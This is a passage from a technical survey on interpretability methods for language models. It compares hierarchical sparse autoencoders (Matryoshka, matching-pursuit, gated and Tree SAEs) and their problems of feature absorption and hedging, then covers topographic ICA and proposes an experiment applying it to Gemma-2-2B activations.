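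Some distortion remains even when the tree has only two nodes, a parent and its child. Tilting the labrador atom about 17 degrees towards "dog" lowers the penalty from 2.41 to 2.30 and reduces the dog latent's activation from 1 to 0.69. If the norm is the largest absolute value instead, the true atoms give a penalty of 2, and tilting does not lower it.

An SAE for a language model has thousands of latents, so there is usually a spare place. The penalty alone therefore does not prevent absorption, and most hierarchical SAEs change the reconstruction loss or the encoder instead.

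### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require general latents to work without the specific ones. They fix an order for the latents and choose several prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Apart from a term for dead latents, the loss is

$$\sum_i \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents only.

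Suppose the first prefix contains only the dog latent. On a labrador token, the first reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if that latent is on. If it is off, the reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. Absorption by any later latent therefore raises the loss, however many later latents there are. But if "dog" and a combined atom are both in the first prefix, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption does not raise the loss. The same is true of any block of latents that the prefixes never separate. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the prefix lengths at random during training, which separates such blocks.

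A Matryoshka SAE keeps the order from general to specific, but it does not record each latent's parent, and a specific latent can fire when the general one is off.

In a test with a known tree of features in 20 dimensions, a standard SAE's parent latents stopped firing whenever a child feature was present. In a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents, the parent latents kept firing, and the atoms closely matched the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption and better concept detection and removal, but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews similar results from SAEBench but notes that the faults do not disappear entirely.

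Hedging is probably one remaining fault, because a short prefix is a dictionary with too few atoms. If a fifth of dog tokens are labradors, the best single atom for the first prefix is tilted about 13 degrees from "dog" towards "labrador", which lowers that prefix's average error from 0.20 to 0.15. Later latents have to undo the tilt for dogs that aren't labradors.

### Fitting what is left over

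*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit, in which each new atom fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. The motivation is *conditional orthogonality*, the paper's term for a geometric pattern in which atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, while atoms on the same level may overlap. After each step, the residual is exactly at right angles to the atom just chosen, so the next atom tends to describe something new.

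The test data had 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, for 20 features in total. Standard SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE avoided this but gave sibling atoms negative inner products that the true siblings did not have. Hedging would explain these negative inner products. If a parent's atom contains the average of its children, each child's atom only has to supply the difference from that average, and these differences point away from one another. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the overlaps between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar.

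This method keeps only the classical rule's idea of explaining one part of the data before the next. It has no tree and does not require the encoder to choose a parent before its child. It also does not remove the incentive for a combined atom. If the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, their inner products with the labrador token are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the encoder picks the combined atom, which explains the whole token.

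The order of selection need not run from general to specific either. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of SAE on handwritten digits. The first atoms it chose looked like whole digits and later ones like pen strokes, which the paper describes as coarse to fine. In a hierarchy of concepts, a parent must be active at least as often as any of its children, but the atoms with the largest coefficients, which tended to be chosen early, were used slightly less often than the others.

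### Gates and graded penalties

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the classical rule into the encoder. They start from a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a concept such as "corgi" as a direction for "dog" plus a direction for "corgi, given dog", and that the second kind of direction lies in a small subspace. Their model has two levels:

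1. A TopK SAE selects 32 general latents.
2. Each selected latent has a small SAE of its own, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and activates one of 16 or 64 sublatents.
3. The output adds up the general atoms and the contributions of the sublatents.

A sublatent can't fire unless its parent does, so the model enforces the rule strictly, but only for two levels. It also makes the children of a parent mutually exclusive, which suits dog breeds but not properties that can occur together, such as a dog's breed and age.

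The limit of 32 applies only to general latents, so active children don't count toward it. This matches the case of zero weight on the labrador group, where the correct code and a spare root tie. Another term in the loss slightly favours general latents that reconstruct the data without their children. If the top level has a spare place, that term favours a general latent for labradors, because its atom reproduces labrador tokens exactly and the dog atom doesn't. The design therefore weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it.

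The results fit this account. On layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, Muchane and colleagues' model showed less absorption than standard SAEs, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Their model also reconstructed the data better, but it had many more atoms. On translated sentences, about 3.8 of its eight most active latents were shared between English and French, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE, which suggests slightly less duplication of concepts across languages.

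A milder approach is to vary the sparsity penalty by level. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption. This method keeps a ranking of levels but does not link individual latents, and a child can fire without its parent.

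Suppose an $\ell_1$ penalty gives the parent a weight of $a$ per unit and the child a weight of $b$. The correct labrador code then has a penalty of $a + b$, and a combined atom with the child's weight has a penalty of $1.41\,b$. The correct code has the lower penalty only if $a$ is below $0.41\,b$, so $a = b/2$ is not small enough, but $a = b/4$ is. Even then, a combined atom in the group with the lower weight has a penalty of only $1.41\,a$, which is again less than that of the correct code.

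### Testing whether a parent and child belong together

Researchers usually look for hierarchies in an SAE without explicit links by finding pairs of latents in which the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this criterion *activation coverage* and shows that it often pairs unrelated latents.

One cause is latents that fire very often. In one of their SAEs, a latent with no discernible meaning was active on 20 per cent of tokens and counted as the parent of many specific latents. Weak activations can have the same effect. A latent for times of day and days of the week covered a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it was barely active on those words. The tree norm also permits weakly active parents, as when it leaves one on at 0.05.

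Cao and colleagues therefore add a *reconstruction condition*. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take the classifier's direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

$$\min\big(d^{*\top} d_{\text{child}},\; d^{*\top} d_{\text{parent}}\big),$$

so both atoms must help to build the concept. The political latent then fails as a child of the time latent, while two genuine children pass.

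The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself. Cao and colleagues found a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" whose atom matched the direction for "Monday" better than the atom of the time latent did. An absorbing pair can also meet the condition. With the dog atom $(1, 0)$, the combined atom $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $d^*$ along the combined atom, the score is 0.71 even though the dog latent is off on every labrador, a failure that measuring coverage reveals.

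The score also depends on what the classifier learns. Suppose the data contain labradors at $(1, 1)$, other dogs at $(1, 0)$ and everything else at $(0, 0)$. The labrador classifier with the widest margin uses only the direction $(0, 1)$, because other dogs are the hardest cases to exclude. The dog atom then scores zero, even though it is the correct parent. Classifiers trained on noisy activations may put some weight on "dog", but a low score doesn't prove that a pair is unrelated.

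#### The Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues' own design, the Tree SAE, combines a strict gate with nested reconstruction. The latents form two or four layers, and each latent below the top has at most one assigned parent, in an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the layers up to any given depth must together reconstruct the input. The Tree SAE keeps the classical rule and its explicit tree, and adds the nested reconstruction loss, which penalises turning a general latent off.

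The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active:

- On absorption and splitting, the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs were about equal, and both were better than TopK.
- The matching-pursuit SAE did worse than TopK on both, though it reconstructed the data best.
- The Tree SAE reconstructed the data better than TopK and Matryoshka did.

To test the hierarchy, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a parent-child pair as valid if both atoms were among the five that best matched the classifier's direction. The Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than the other SAEs, even when the researchers ignored its tree and searched for pairs by coverage. The links assigned by the tree were only slightly more reliable than the pairs found by that search. The test favours the Tree SAE because Cao and colleagues designed the model to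 satisfy the condition that the test measures, although some of its links still failed that condition.

### Several parents and unknown trees

A guide dog is both a dog and an aid for blind people, so a latent for guide dogs should have two parents. Each atom and its descendants can still form a group, but the two parents' groups now overlap without one containing the other, so the one-pass algorithm no longer gives the correct solution. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and inner products of 2 for each parent and 3 for the child, the correct solution gives both parents the same value, but the one-pass algorithm gives 1.29 to whichever parent comes first and 1.16 to the other. Jenatton and colleagues point to slower methods for general overlapping groups.

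The incentive to use a combined atom also grows. If the child and its two parents are at right angles to one another and each has strength 1, the correct code has a penalty of 3.83, while a single combined atom at a spare root has a penalty of 1.73.

Overlapping groups of this kind require *all* of a child's parents to be active, but sometimes one should be enough. The word "jaguar" can refer to an animal or a car, so its latent should be able to fire with either parent. Norms built from groups cannot encode this rule, because they also allow the intersection of any two allowed supports. The intersection of "animal, jaguar" and "car, jaguar" is "jaguar" alone, with neither parent active. A Tree SAE allows only one parent per latent, so it would need either a separate latent for each sense or a single "jaguar" latent at the root.

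The tree is usually unknown. Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 tree shapes on image patches and chose among them using separate validation data. They note that dictionary learning provides no way to choose the shape automatically. A search like theirs is feasible for a dictionary of 401 atoms, but hardly for one of 24,576.

The Tree SAE adjusts its tree during training by periodically reassigning children that have not fired for ten million tokens to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error per child. In one comparison, this reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8 per cent to almost zero. But the procedure chooses parents by error rather than meaning, and it moves only dead children, so a child that fires occasionally under an unsuitable parent stays there. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues turn all the remaining dead children into roots. These latents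 can then fire without an active parent, but so can a combined atom that occupies one of these spare roots.

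## Topographic ICA and neighbouring features

Atoms can also be arranged on a map, where each has neighbours instead of the parent it would have in a tree. Related atoms can then shade into one another, without anyone having to set boundaries between groups. *Topographic ICA* learns the atoms and their arrangement on the map together. It extends ordinary independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski used to obtain edge filters from natural scenes.

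### Independent components

Hyvärinen and Oja introduce ICA in *Independent Component Analysis* with the example of two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In the equation $x = Dz$, $x$ represents the recordings, $z$ the voices and $D$ the weights. ICA assumes that the entries of $z$, called *components*, are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

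Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this can be enough to identify $D$. If the components are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian and the columns of $D$ are linearly independent, the data determine $D$ up to the order, sign and length of its columns. The reasoning also suggests an algorithm:

1. Whiten the data, so that every direction has variance one and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. Finding $D$ is then a matter of finding the right rotation.
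2. Correlations cannot reveal the rotation, because white data stay white however one rotates them.
3. Mixing independent variables makes them look more Gaussian, so the true components lie along the directions where the data look least Gaussian.

Suppose each of two components is zero 90 per cent of the time and otherwise $\pm\sqrt{10}$, so it has variance 1 and kurtosis 7. In the direction halfway between the two components, the kurtosis falls to 3.5. If both components were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero in every direction, and nothing would distinguish the true components' directions from the others.

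Comon's theorem requires the components to be independent, whereas Hillar and Sommer's theorem for sparse codes instead requires some coefficients to be exactly zero. Comon's theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as components, so ordinary ICA finds at most 768 components in a 768-dimensional layer. A layer in superposition doesn't meet this requirement because it represents more features than it has dimensions.

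The limit applies more to the codes than to the atoms. In 2004, Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showed that the data still determine the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary if the components are independent, none is Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel. But with such a dictionary, many codes reproduce each data vector, and an algorithm that searches for a rotation cannot find the atoms.

### Uncorrelated but active together

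The components that ICA finds in real data are often not independent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, use the remaining dependence to decide which components belong near each other. They concentrate on components that tend to be large at the same moments even though their signs are unrelated. Two such components can share an activity level $\sigma$:

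$$z_1 = \sigma e_1, \qquad z_2 = \sigma e_2 ,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent of each other and of $\sigma$, with mean zero.

Suppose $z_i = \sigma e_i$, where $\sigma$ is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 otherwise, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have size 1 or 2 and a random sign. The correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is zero because their signs are independent. But they are active together on 10 per cent of inputs, whereas independent components that were each active equally often would be active together on 1 per cent, and their squares have a correlation of 0.71. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the square of a component its *energy*, and this dependence a correlation of energies.

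*Independent subspace analysis*, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer published in 2000, divides the components into separate groups. Components in the same group may share an activity level, but the groups are independent of each other. If the $e_i$ are Gaussian, the data inside a group have no preferred axes, so the data can at best determine the group's subspace, as with the group lasso. Fabian Theis proved in 2006 that independent subspaces are unique if none splits further into independent parts and none is Gaussian.

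Topographic ICA replaces the separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods. The analyst places the components on a line or a grid and sets $h(i,j)$ to 1 if $i$ and $j$ are close and to 0 otherwise. Each component's activity level depends on hidden sources in its neighbourhood, so nearby components share some sources and distant ones share none. The exact likelihood of this model is intractable, and Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. With one of the functions they tested, this means minimising

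$$\sum_n \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_i h(i,j)\,\big(w_i^\top x^{(n)}\big)^2}$$

over perpendicular unit vectors $w_i$, where $x^{(n)}$ is a whitened data vector. The inner sum is the total energy of the neighbourhood around $j$. If every neighbourhood contains one component, the objective is a sum of absolute values and the method is a form of ordinary ICA. If the neighbourhoods are separate blocks, it is independent subspace analysis.

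### The same objective as a group penalty

The square root of a sum of squares is a Euclidean norm, so this objective is a group lasso penalty with overlapping groups. Take six units on a ring, where each neighbourhood consists of a unit and the units on either side. Unit 1 is active with a coefficient of 1, and a second unit joins it with the same coefficient:

| Position of the second unit | Penalty with both active | Threshold for the second unit |
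|---|---|---|
| Next to unit 1 | 4.83 | $\lambda$ |
| Two places away | 5.41 | $2\lambda$ |
| Three places away | 6 | $3\lambda$ |

The $\ell_1$ penalty is 2 in every case. The last column shows how large the second atom's inner product with the residual must be for activating it to lower the objective. Each unit belongs to three neighbourhoods, and a neighbourhood that is already active adds nothing to the threshold. An active unit therefore lowers the threshold for its neighbours, whereas under the exclusive lasso it raises the threshold for related units.

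An inactive unit between two active ones has a threshold of zero, because all three of its neighbourhoods are active. Any interference then turns it on. The group lasso has this problem only within its fixed groups, but on a map it can arise wherever two active units lie close together.

In *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011), Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues used this penalty to learn an overcomplete dictionary, following a 2009 design by Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They arranged 400 atoms on a 20 × 20 grid with joined edges and trained them on 100,000 whitened image patches of 144 pixels each. The groups were all the 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 squares on the grid. They solved for each patch's code instead of applying linear filters to the patch.

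The atoms formed smooth maps like those of topographic ICA, so the penalty can produce a map without requiring perpendicular filters or a square dictionary. But Mairal and colleagues compared the maps only by eye and chose $\lambda$ partly because it gave "visually interesting dictionaries". The experiment does not show that the map improved the codes.

### Maps of edges and pooled units

Hyvärinen and colleagues ran topographic ICA on 50,000 patches of wildlife photographs, each 16 × 16 pixels. They kept the 160 directions with the most variance and arranged 160 units on a grid that wrapped around at its borders. The atoms were localised, oriented edges, much like those from ordinary ICA, but neighbours on the grid had similar positions, orientations or spatial frequencies.

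Neighbours differed greatly in *phase*, the position of the light and dark stripes. This is partly because neighbours must have uncorrelated outputs but should be active on the same patches. Two striped patterns a quarter of a cycle apart meet both requirements. As the stripes in the image shift, the outputs of the two patterns vary as $a\cos\phi$ and $a\sin\phi$, so the sum of their squares stays at $a^2$.

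A neighbourhood's energy therefore behaves like a *complex cell*, a neuron in V1 that responds most strongly to stripes of a particular orientation but tolerates shifts in them. Hyvärinen and colleagues tested this with larger patches, 625 units and neighbourhoods of 5 × 5. When they varied the phase of a striped pattern, a neighbourhood's weakest response was usually at least half its strongest, a tolerance that single filters did not show. Neighbourhoods also tolerated changes in position better than single filters did, and were about as selective for orientation.

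The analogue in interpretability would be a pool of latents that detects a family of related values without distinguishing its members. In the earlier example of weekdays on a circle, the pool has the same energy for every day, so it detects that a weekday is present, and the individual coefficients show which one.

### What the data determine and what the analyst imposes

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with 20 components on a ring. Given the true neighbourhoods, the algorithm recovered the components and their order from several random starts. When they made the neighbourhoods too narrow, it found the order only in patches. Somewhat wider neighbourhoods improved convergence. These results are evidence that the method works when its model is correct, but they do not prove identifiability.

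The algorithm could recover individual components here, which independent subspace analysis with Gaussian $e_i$ cannot do. This is plausibly because neighbouring components share only part of their activity, so each is sometimes active when a given neighbour is not. The map's origin and orientation remain arbitrary, since shifting or reflecting the whole map does not change the objective.

On real data, nobody knows the true neighbourhoods. Hyvärinen and colleagues say they chose two dimensions only for ease of viewing, and the size of the neighbourhoods changed their results. With 3 × 3 squares, spatial frequency strongly influenced the layout. With 5 × 5 squares, position and orientation dominated and the atoms became longer. A smaller, cross-shaped neighbourhood of five units produced hardly any order. The layout therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the images.

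Every component on a grid also has neighbours, even if it is unrelated to them. Hyvärinen and colleagues analysed magnetic recordings from a person's head, using 20 components arranged in a ring. The signals from biting were grouped together in practically every run. In one run, the heartbeat was next to the signal from a digital watch, but runs from other random starting points did not consistently reproduce this. An analyst who saw only that one map might have wrongly inferred a connection between the two.

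The pooling can also be learned. Hyvärinen's *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, describes a two-layer model from 2010 that learns both the filters and the weights that combine them. Learning the pooling removes the fixed grid, but also the map that makes the result easy to view.

### Overcomplete and non-negative codes

Two parts of topographic ICA fail with an overcomplete dictionary. First, 4,096 filters cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. Second, the outputs of overlapping filters are correlated even when the data contain no features. On white Gaussian noise, two unit filters with a cosine of 0.5 have outputs with a correlation of 0.5 and energies with a correlation of 0.25. An analyst who pools linear outputs would mistake this correlation for evidence that features occur together.

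Solving for the codes, as Mairal and colleagues did, reduces this problem because the solver can attribute shared evidence to one atom. A one-pass ReLU encoder cannot do this, nor can it lower a latent's threshold when a neighbour fires. The neighbourhood penalty can thus still be used with an overcomplete dictionary, but ICA's guarantee no longer holds.

Non-negative codes cause a different problem, because topographic ICA requires uncorrelated outputs. In the earlier example, the two components were uncorrelated only because their signs were random. If both are always positive and still have size 1 or 2, their correlation is 0.89, so topographic ICA cannot return both true components. Features in a language model that occur together and never go negative are correlated in the same way.

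*Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) drops the requirement that neighbouring features have uncorrelated values, so both their values and their energies can be correlated. This suits non-negative features better, but does not by itself solve the overcomplete case.

The penalty works with non-negative codes because it depends only on squares. If the two opposite latents that replace a signed coefficient lie in the same neighbourhoods, their total energy is the square of that coefficient. A map can also suit a circular feature. Four non-negative latents along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ cover the plane, and each point activates at most two of them. If the latents form a loop on the map in that order, any two that are active together are neighbours.

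### Evidence from language models

#### Ordinary ICA on activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ordinary ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The standard algorithm worked poorly because a few activation vectors are far longer than the rest. With a million vectors per layer and a strict convergence test, it converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. This rose to 10 when Liu and Han scaled every vector to length one and accepted a fit once 95 per cent of the components had converged.

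The components were much less Gaussian than random directions, and people could interpret many of them. On SAEBench, the components were competitive with released SAEs at predicting concepts from a few units, and better at targeted edits that used a small or moderate number of units. Some but not all of the components closely matched SAE atoms.

Non-Gaussian directions are therefore useful in these models. But ICA returns such directions whether or not the components are independent, and under superposition it has fewer components than there are features. So Comon's theorem does not justify calling these directions the network's true features. Liu and Han also did not arrange the components on a map.

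#### Latents that fire in the same passages

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether SAE latents that are active together also have similar atoms. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and treated two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They counted co-occurrences over 50,000 documents and grouped the latents by these counts, without using the atoms.

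The atoms turned out to carry information about the groups. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text, and the atoms of each occupied their own region. Li and colleagues used two controls:

- They grouped the atoms by cosine and compared these groups with the ones from co-occurrence. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly permuted labels.
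- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its atom. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

This rules out chance, but with thousands of latents, even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. The SAE may also have created part of the relationship, and neither control excludes this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, atoms took on components of features that co-occurred with their own, which makes co-occurring atoms more similar even when the true features are perpendicular.

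The relationship also differs from that in topographic ICA, where neighbouring filters are perpendicular in the whitened data and only their energies are correlated. Two latents can be neighbours on such a map without having similar atoms. A block of 256 tokens is also long enough for two latents to share a subject without ever being active on the same token.

#### Squared projections as latents

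*Bilinear autoencoders* come closer to pooled energies. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents of the form

$$z_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,(w_j^\top x)^2 .$$

If $C_{ij}$ were the neighbourhood function $h(i,j)$, this would be the energy of a neighbourhood in topographic ICA. Here the pools are learned, with 99.9 per cent of the entries of $C$ set to zero. Pools may overlap, but they do not lie on a grid. Weights can also be negative, so a latent can respond to one direction and be suppressed by another, which a neighbourhood energy cannot do.

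The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of entries of the activation vector $x$ instead of $x$ itself. These products are the same for $x$ and $-x$, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. However, the reconstruction does not distinguish $x$ from $-x$ even when they mean different things.

Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Pooled latents reconstructed the products better than single squares on every layer they tested, and on layer 18, five dimensions captured most pooled latents well. One latent placed uses of the word "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used an earlier version of the method in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

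These results suggest that multi-dimensional structure is common. Better reconstruction is weak evidence for that, though, because a single square is the simplest kind of pool. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so it is unclear whether Qwen uses the pools.

They also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, whereas the space spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. This resembles independent subspace analysis, where the data determine a subspace but not its axes. However, this agreement is for one large space of products, not for each pool's subspace, so it does not show that the pools are identifiable.

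#### Dependence between tokens

Latents can also depend on each other across positions in a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the usual SAE loss adds up a separate term for each token. Interpreted as a statistical model, this loss assumes that the codes of different tokens are independent. Real activations are far from independent. In two language models, the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens accounted for as much as 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. The number of dimensions that activations occupy also grew with position in the text, whereas a TopK SAE allows the same number of active latents at every position.

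An SAE's codes can still be dependent across tokens, because the loss allows such dependence even though it doesn't reward it. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as an accurate SAE has active latents, some nearby activations must have different sets of active latents. Smooth changes over a passage can then look like abrupt switches between latents.

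Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from the preceding tokens and a part that is new information, which gets a sparse code. In the terms of topographic ICA, a document's subject could act as an activity level $\sigma$ that many latents share for hundreds of tokens. The groups that Li and colleagues found may reflect such slowly changing influences more than any closer relationship between latents.

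#### Models trained to have a map

A language model's own units can also be arranged in a map. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, placed the units of each attention layer on a grid during training. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and in a Topoformer each unit of a key interacts with a local pool of query units. The layer's output connections are also local.

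In a 16-layer model, nearby units came to respond similarly. Clear regions formed for sentences about living or non-living things and for concrete or abstract meanings, but only weak ones formed for grammatical agreement. The model scored 75.3 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 76.9 for a control without the map and 78.1 for a control with several attention heads per layer.

The constraints therefore reduced performance only slightly on those tasks. But Binhuraib and colleagues built the map into the model, and it arranges the model's own units. An ordinary language model has no such constraint, and any map of its latents comes from the analyst's tool. The Topoformer shows that training can organise language on a grid, but it is not evidence that the features of other models already have a two-dimensional order.

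### A test that would be informative

No one appears to have published a test of topographic ICA on language-model activations. Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient choice, since ordinary ICA already works on it and its 2,304 dimensions fill a 48 × 48 grid exactly. The test could run as follows:

1. Scale and whiten the activations of one layer, then fit topographic ICA with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods from several random starts.
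2. On new documents, measure how quickly the correlation of energies falls with distance on the grid, and record which components are neighbours in every run. Whole documents must be kept apart because tokens from the same text are not independent.
3. Check whether a neighbourhood's energy detects a known family, such as weekdays or months, better than its best single component does. Then remove the neighbourhood's subspace and see whether the model's predictions about that family change.

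The comparison needs a control with shuffled neighbourhoods, but shuffling the grid positions before training would achieve nothing. The components start at random, so training would find an equivalent map under different labels. Three other controls would be more useful:

- **Shuffle the positions after training.** Each pool then contains nine unrelated components. If the real pools are no better at detecting families, the map has no practical value.
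- **Give each component eight random partners and train again.** The pools keep their size but no longer form a plane. If they do as well as the grid, pooling helps but the two-dimensional layout does not.
- **Remove the dependence from the data.** Fit ordinary ICA, shuffle each component's values across tokens separately, and recombine them. Any order that topographic ICA still finds comes from the method.

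Repeating the test after subtracting what earlier tokens predict would show whether neighbours share more than a document's subject. If the grid beat all three controls, the next step would be an overcomplete dictionary with the neighbourhood penalty and codes solved separately for each input. Comparing non-negative and signed versions would show whether the map depends on the sign of the coefficients. Random partners would be an especially important control there, because a 3 × 3 neighbourhood gives each latent only eight immediate neighbours, and the true relationships among thousands of features may not fit on a plane.
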